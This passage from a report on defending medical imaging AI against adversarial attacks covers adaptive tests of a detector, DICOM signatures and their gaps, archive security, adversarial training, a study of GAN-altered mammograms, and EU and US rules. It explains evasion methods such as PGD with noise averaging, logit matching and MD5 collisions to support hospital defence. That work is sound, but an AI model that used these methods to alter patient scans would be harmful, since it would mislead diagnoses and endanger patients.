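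A convincing test would first let PGD keep running after the diagnosis changes, an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. It would then average gradients over the noise and, as a separate attack, alter scans so that their logits resemble those of clean scans with the opposite diagnosis. Taking 100 steps with 30 noise draws each requires 3,000 forward and backward passes per scan, which is practical on one graphics card.

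The researchers would also need to set the threshold on clean scans from several hospitals, at a false positive rate much lower than 3%. They would need to try larger budgets and repeated submissions, and publish the joint evasion rate for the best attack on each scan. Informed attackers evaded Roth's detector and feature squeezing, so a hospital should assume they can evade this one too until such a test shows otherwise.

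## Safeguards around the detector

A hospital can protect its AI without having to recognise an attack. It can check that nobody has changed a scan since the scanner created it, restrict access to the archive, or use a classifier that is harder to fool. None of these stops every attack, and a detector is useful mainly against the ones they miss.

### Signing a scan and checking the signature

After breaking five medical defences, Levy and colleagues advised hospitals to rely on network security and digital signatures instead. The DICOM format already has fields for signatures. A scanner that uses them signs images with a private key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but creating one requires the private key.

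DICOM (2024) defines a "creator" signature for the machine that makes the image. For a chest X-ray, the process is as follows:

1. When engineers install the scanner, they give it a private key and a certificate, which states whose public key matches it.
2. After taking the X-ray, the scanner gathers the fields to sign. These include at least the pixel data, the file's unique identifiers and any details of the equipment.
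3. It writes these fields one after another as a single stream of bytes and runs a hash function on the stream. SHA-256, one of the permitted functions, turns a stream of any length into a digest of 256 bits.
4. It encrypts the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, which the scanner stores in the file with the certificate and a list of the signed fields.

The computer that runs the classifier then checks the file before resizing the image:

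1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to a scanner the hospital trusts.
2. It confirms that the list of signed fields includes the pixel data.
3. It rebuilds the stream of bytes from the file it received and computes the digest again.
4. It decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two digests. If they differ, it refuses to run the classifier.

If an attacker raises one pixel by one grey level, about half of the bits in the image's 256-bit hash change. The signature check therefore works equally well for perturbations of any size, including those too small for a detector to notice. Knowing the classifier's weights doesn't help the attacker, because there is no gradient to follow towards a valid signature.

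The choice of hash function matters. DICOM (2026) still permits MD5, although it notes that MD5's inventors advise against using it. Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, so a dishonest insider could in principle create such a pair, get the harmless image signed, and later replace it with the other. Altering an X-ray that someone else has already signed is much harder.

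### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can show that nobody has changed an image since it was signed, but only if the private key is still secret. Levy and colleagues' claim that signatures can "provably guarantee" that nobody has tampered with an image is therefore too broad. Malware on the scanner could alter the pixels before the scanner signs the image, and an intruder who copies the key could sign anything.

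A signature also doesn't show that the person who supplied the image is honest. A clinic that perturbs its own picture of a mole to get a claim paid may control the camera, the computer and any signing key. A photograph that a patient takes with a phone normally has no DICOM signature. DICOM (2026) describes a second signature that a technician or doctor can add when approving an image, using a certificate tied to a login or smart card. This shows who approved the image, but that person probably can't see a faint perturbation.

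An attacker may also be able to avoid the check by deleting the signature, so the host has to reject unsigned files. DCMTK, an open-source toolkit for DICOM software, has a setting that does this, but it accepts any kind of signature, even one that covers only the equipment details. The host should therefore also check that the signature covers the pixels.

A creator signature does not have to cover the patient's name, so someone could put another patient's name on a signed X-ray without invalidating the signature, unless the manufacturer chose to sign the name too. This attack does not require perturbing the image, so there would be no perturbation for a detector to flag.

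| Where someone changes the pixels | Would a signature check catch it? |
|---|---|
| In the archive or on the network | Yes, if the scanner signs its files and the host rejects unsigned ones |
| On the scanner, before signing | No |
| In a clinic that submits its own photograph | No |
| Inside the AI product, after the check | No |

A detector could help in the last three rows, and in the first wherever scanners don't sign their images. But the dishonest clinic is well placed to evade a detector, because it can take its time preparing the image and may be able to buy the product and practise on it.

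### Harmless changes that break a signature

Signatures can also fail on files that nobody has attacked. Lossy compression can cause this because it changes the pixels. DICOM (2025), a proposal to revise the signature rules, warns that some compressed formats let software split the pixel data into different fragments, which can invalidate a signature even if the picture looks the same.

Hospitals often remove identifying details before sending scans to an outside company. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* points out that most ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the picture, so removing it means changing pixels, which would break the digital signature. Replacing a study's identifier would also break the signature, because the identifier is one of the signed fields.

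Under rules in DICOM (2022) that manufacturers can choose to follow, a system that receives a signed file should verify it wherever possible. Before passing the file on, the system removes any signature that permitted formatting changes may have broken and adds a new one covering the fields it could verify.

The classifier's host may then receive a file signed by the archive instead of the scanner. An intruder who controls the archive could alter a scan and sign it again, and the host would accept it. The hospital has to decide which machines may re-sign images and protect them as carefully as the scanners. Where possible, the AI product should receive its copy of each image before any system reprocesses the image.

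### How widely hospitals use signatures

There seems to be no current survey of how many scanners sign their images, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. The DICOM standard lets manufacturers leave signatures out, and Levy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that only some scanners could create them. An expert quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* says manufacturers haven't implemented most of the standard's security features, so hospitals can't use them.

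Managing the keys is another obstacle. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributes slow adoption to the lack of a widely used system for issuing and checking certificates. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) suggests that hospitals may need shared technical profiles and test tools before they can deploy signatures. DICOM leaves each site to decide how to issue and distribute certificates, so someone at the hospital has to do this.

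The standard's cryptography has also aged. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, says most certificate authorities and software libraries no longer support the certificate format that DICOM signatures use. It proposes eight new signature profiles with modern algorithms. It lists as an open issue that products following only the new profiles might be unable to check older signatures.

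If a hospital set its AI product to reject unsigned files today, the product would probably reject most of the hospital's scans. The hospital could start with one scanner whose manufacturer supports signing, reject unsigned files only from that scanner, and ask for signing whenever it buys a new machine. Until scans are signed, automatically comparing them with the originals on the scanner gives some of the same protection.

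### Protecting the archive

Levy and colleagues reasonably advise using ordinary security to keep attackers away from scans, but they treat a hospital's imaging network as a closed system, and many imaging systems aren't closed. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, found 3,627 DICOM servers that anyone could reach over the internet in November and December 2025. Of these, 99.56% accepted connections addressed to a default name instead of requiring the server's own. Only five servers used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM connections.

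These figures cover only servers that were already exposed, so they are weak evidence about hospitals in general. Some servers may also encrypt connections on other ports. Huq and Alves work for a company that sells security products, and they used an internet search engine's records rather than testing the servers. Still, they warn that attackers could upload altered scans using DICOM's command for sending images to a server.

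A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the archive off the public internet, giving each user and machine only the access it needs, and recording who changes which files. Encrypting connections with TLS, the protocol that protects websites, prevents an intruder on the network from altering scans in transit. A gateway can add TLS for older equipment that doesn't support it. Encrypting the stored files protects them if a disk is stolen, but not if someone logs in with a doctor's password, because the archive decrypts the files for that person.

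### Adversarial training of the classifier

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself harder to fool. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current version of the network and trains it to give the attacked images their correct labels. Dong and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

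The inner part searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most within the budget. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on these worst cases. PGD only approximates the inner search, so the network learns to resist the attacks that PGD finds, which may not be the worst ones.

In the linear model of a chest X-ray, with weights $w_i$, the worst perturbation moves the score by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, which is the 1.97 calculated earlier for a budget of 1/255. Training against this perturbation favours small weights. If it set four-fifths of them to zero and left the rest unchanged, the attacker could move the score by only 0.39. A healthy patient's scan that still scored −1.0 after training would then reach at most −0.61, a pneumothorax probability of 35%, and the diagnosis would stay the same.

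Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images because the network stops using weak evidence that an attacker could manipulate too easily. Some of the pixels it learns to ignore may have carried evidence that helped it read clean scans.

In a study of skin lesions, *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) found that adversarial training reduced the success rate of attacks by 58% but lowered clean accuracy by 12% and made training take about 1.8 times as long. When they also compressed and smoothed the images before classification, they blocked 72% of attacks and clean accuracy fell by only 3%.

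These numbers are rough at best. The paper doesn't give the perturbation budget or specify whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. Much of the paper is about poisoned training data, which is a different kind of attack. It also states that the combined defence "preserved 89%" of the original accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%, not 3%, though perhaps the accuracy fell from 92% to 89%.

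The study's 1.8-fold increase in training time suggests that it relied mostly on one-step attacks, which are poor preparation for stronger ones. A one-step attack on every image roughly doubles the computation needed for training, while a ten-step attack multiplies it by about eleven.

Adversarial training can fail completely, as it did in one of the defences that Levy and colleagues broke. The defence averaged the predictions of several networks and included adversarial images in its training data. On lung nodules from CT scans, its accuracy was 84.7% on clean images and 80.4% under the original attack. Levy and colleagues cut its accuracy to zero by computing a one-step perturbation for each network and averaging the perturbations.

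Adversarial training can still help a detector by forcing the attacker to use a larger perturbation to change the diagnosis, which is easier to detect. The gain may be small against an attacker who adapts to both defenses. Joel and colleagues compared detection, adversarial training and the two combined, and found no consistent winner. A developer who wants to combine them should first measure the loss of accuracy on clean images, because it affects every patient, including those at hospitals that nobody attacks.

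### Whether radiologists notice altered scans

A radiologist can still read a scan with a faint perturbation, but a forger can instead change the anatomy it shows. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this with mammograms. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, to add cancerous-looking tissue to normal images and remove it from images of cancer.

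The altered images fooled a cancer classifier in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally read correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319. Unlike the adversarial perturbations discussed so far, these changes aren't limited to a grey level or two per pixel.

Five breast specialists judged whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. They next studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, and then judged 440 new images. The table shows how often each specialist was right before and after this training.

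| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before / after | Real images recognised, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% / 30% | 94% / 85% |
| 13 years | 51% / 65% | 65% / 49% |
| 12 years | 35% / 51% | 100% / 97% |
| 7 years | 71% / 70% | 94% / 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% / 27% | 61% / 65% |

Neither experience nor effort reliably predicted how accurate a reader would be. The two readers who spent the most time on the images were less accurate overall than the other three.

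Training readers to spot altered images was less promising than Zhou and colleagues think. On average, the readers spotted 46% of altered images before training and 49% after, while their accuracy on real images fell from 83% to 78%. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly became better at telling the two apart. The reader with 13 years' experience mostly became more suspicious, spotting 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also rejecting 16 points more of the real ones.

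The test differed from clinical work in ways that could make fakes harder or easier to spot. The researchers reduced the images from up to 4,096 × 3,328 pixels to 1,728 × 1,408, which may have hidden some clues. The readers also had no earlier scans or clinical notes. But they were looking for fakes in a set that was half fake, while a radiologist in a clinic has almost no reason to expect one.

These results are another reason not to ask radiologists whether a flag is correct. The detector at the hypothetical hospital raises about 5,000 false flags and 9.5 true ones a year. If the hospital's radiologists did as well on flagged scans as the best reader did before training, they would confirm about seven of the tampered scans and wrongly call about 300 genuine ones fake.

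Sending a flagged scan to a radiologist for diagnosis is sensible if the change is a faint perturbation, but if someone has added or removed a tumour, the radiologist may make the same mistake as the classifier. The useful evidence then comes from outside the image, such as an earlier scan, the original on the scanner or a signature that no longer matches. A signature check would catch both kinds of change, provided that the scanner signed the image before anyone altered it.

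### What EU and US rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, including AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use inputs designed to make a model go wrong.

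A detector could be one of those measures, but the article doesn't require one, nor does it require an adaptive test or set a maximum joint evasion rate. The manufacturer has to justify measures that suit the risks and circumstances. Signatures and access control might be enough for a product whose output a radiologist always checks, but that choice would be harder to justify for one that works alone on photographs supplied by clinics.

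These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the date to 2 August 2028. European lawmakers are also considering changes to the medical device rules that could affect how the Act applies, so manufacturers should check the current text.

US law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices with software to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA also asks for a threat model, a risk assessment and security testing, including attempts to break into the device. It recommends controls that protect data integrity, and signatures are one such control.

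The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to cause a wrong answer, as a threat manufacturers should consider. It doesn't call for a detector or for testing one with an adaptive attack. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, though a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to show that it meets the law another way. Gerhart and Iyangar want regulators to make adversarial testing mandatory for medical AI.

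A hospital therefore can't infer from a product's approval that anyone has tried to evade its detector. It should ask the manufacturer for the joint evasion rate under an adaptive attack, the false positive rate at which the testers measured it, and the name of whoever designed the attack. The purchasing contract can include the same questions and require the product to verify signatures wherever the hospital's scanners provide them.
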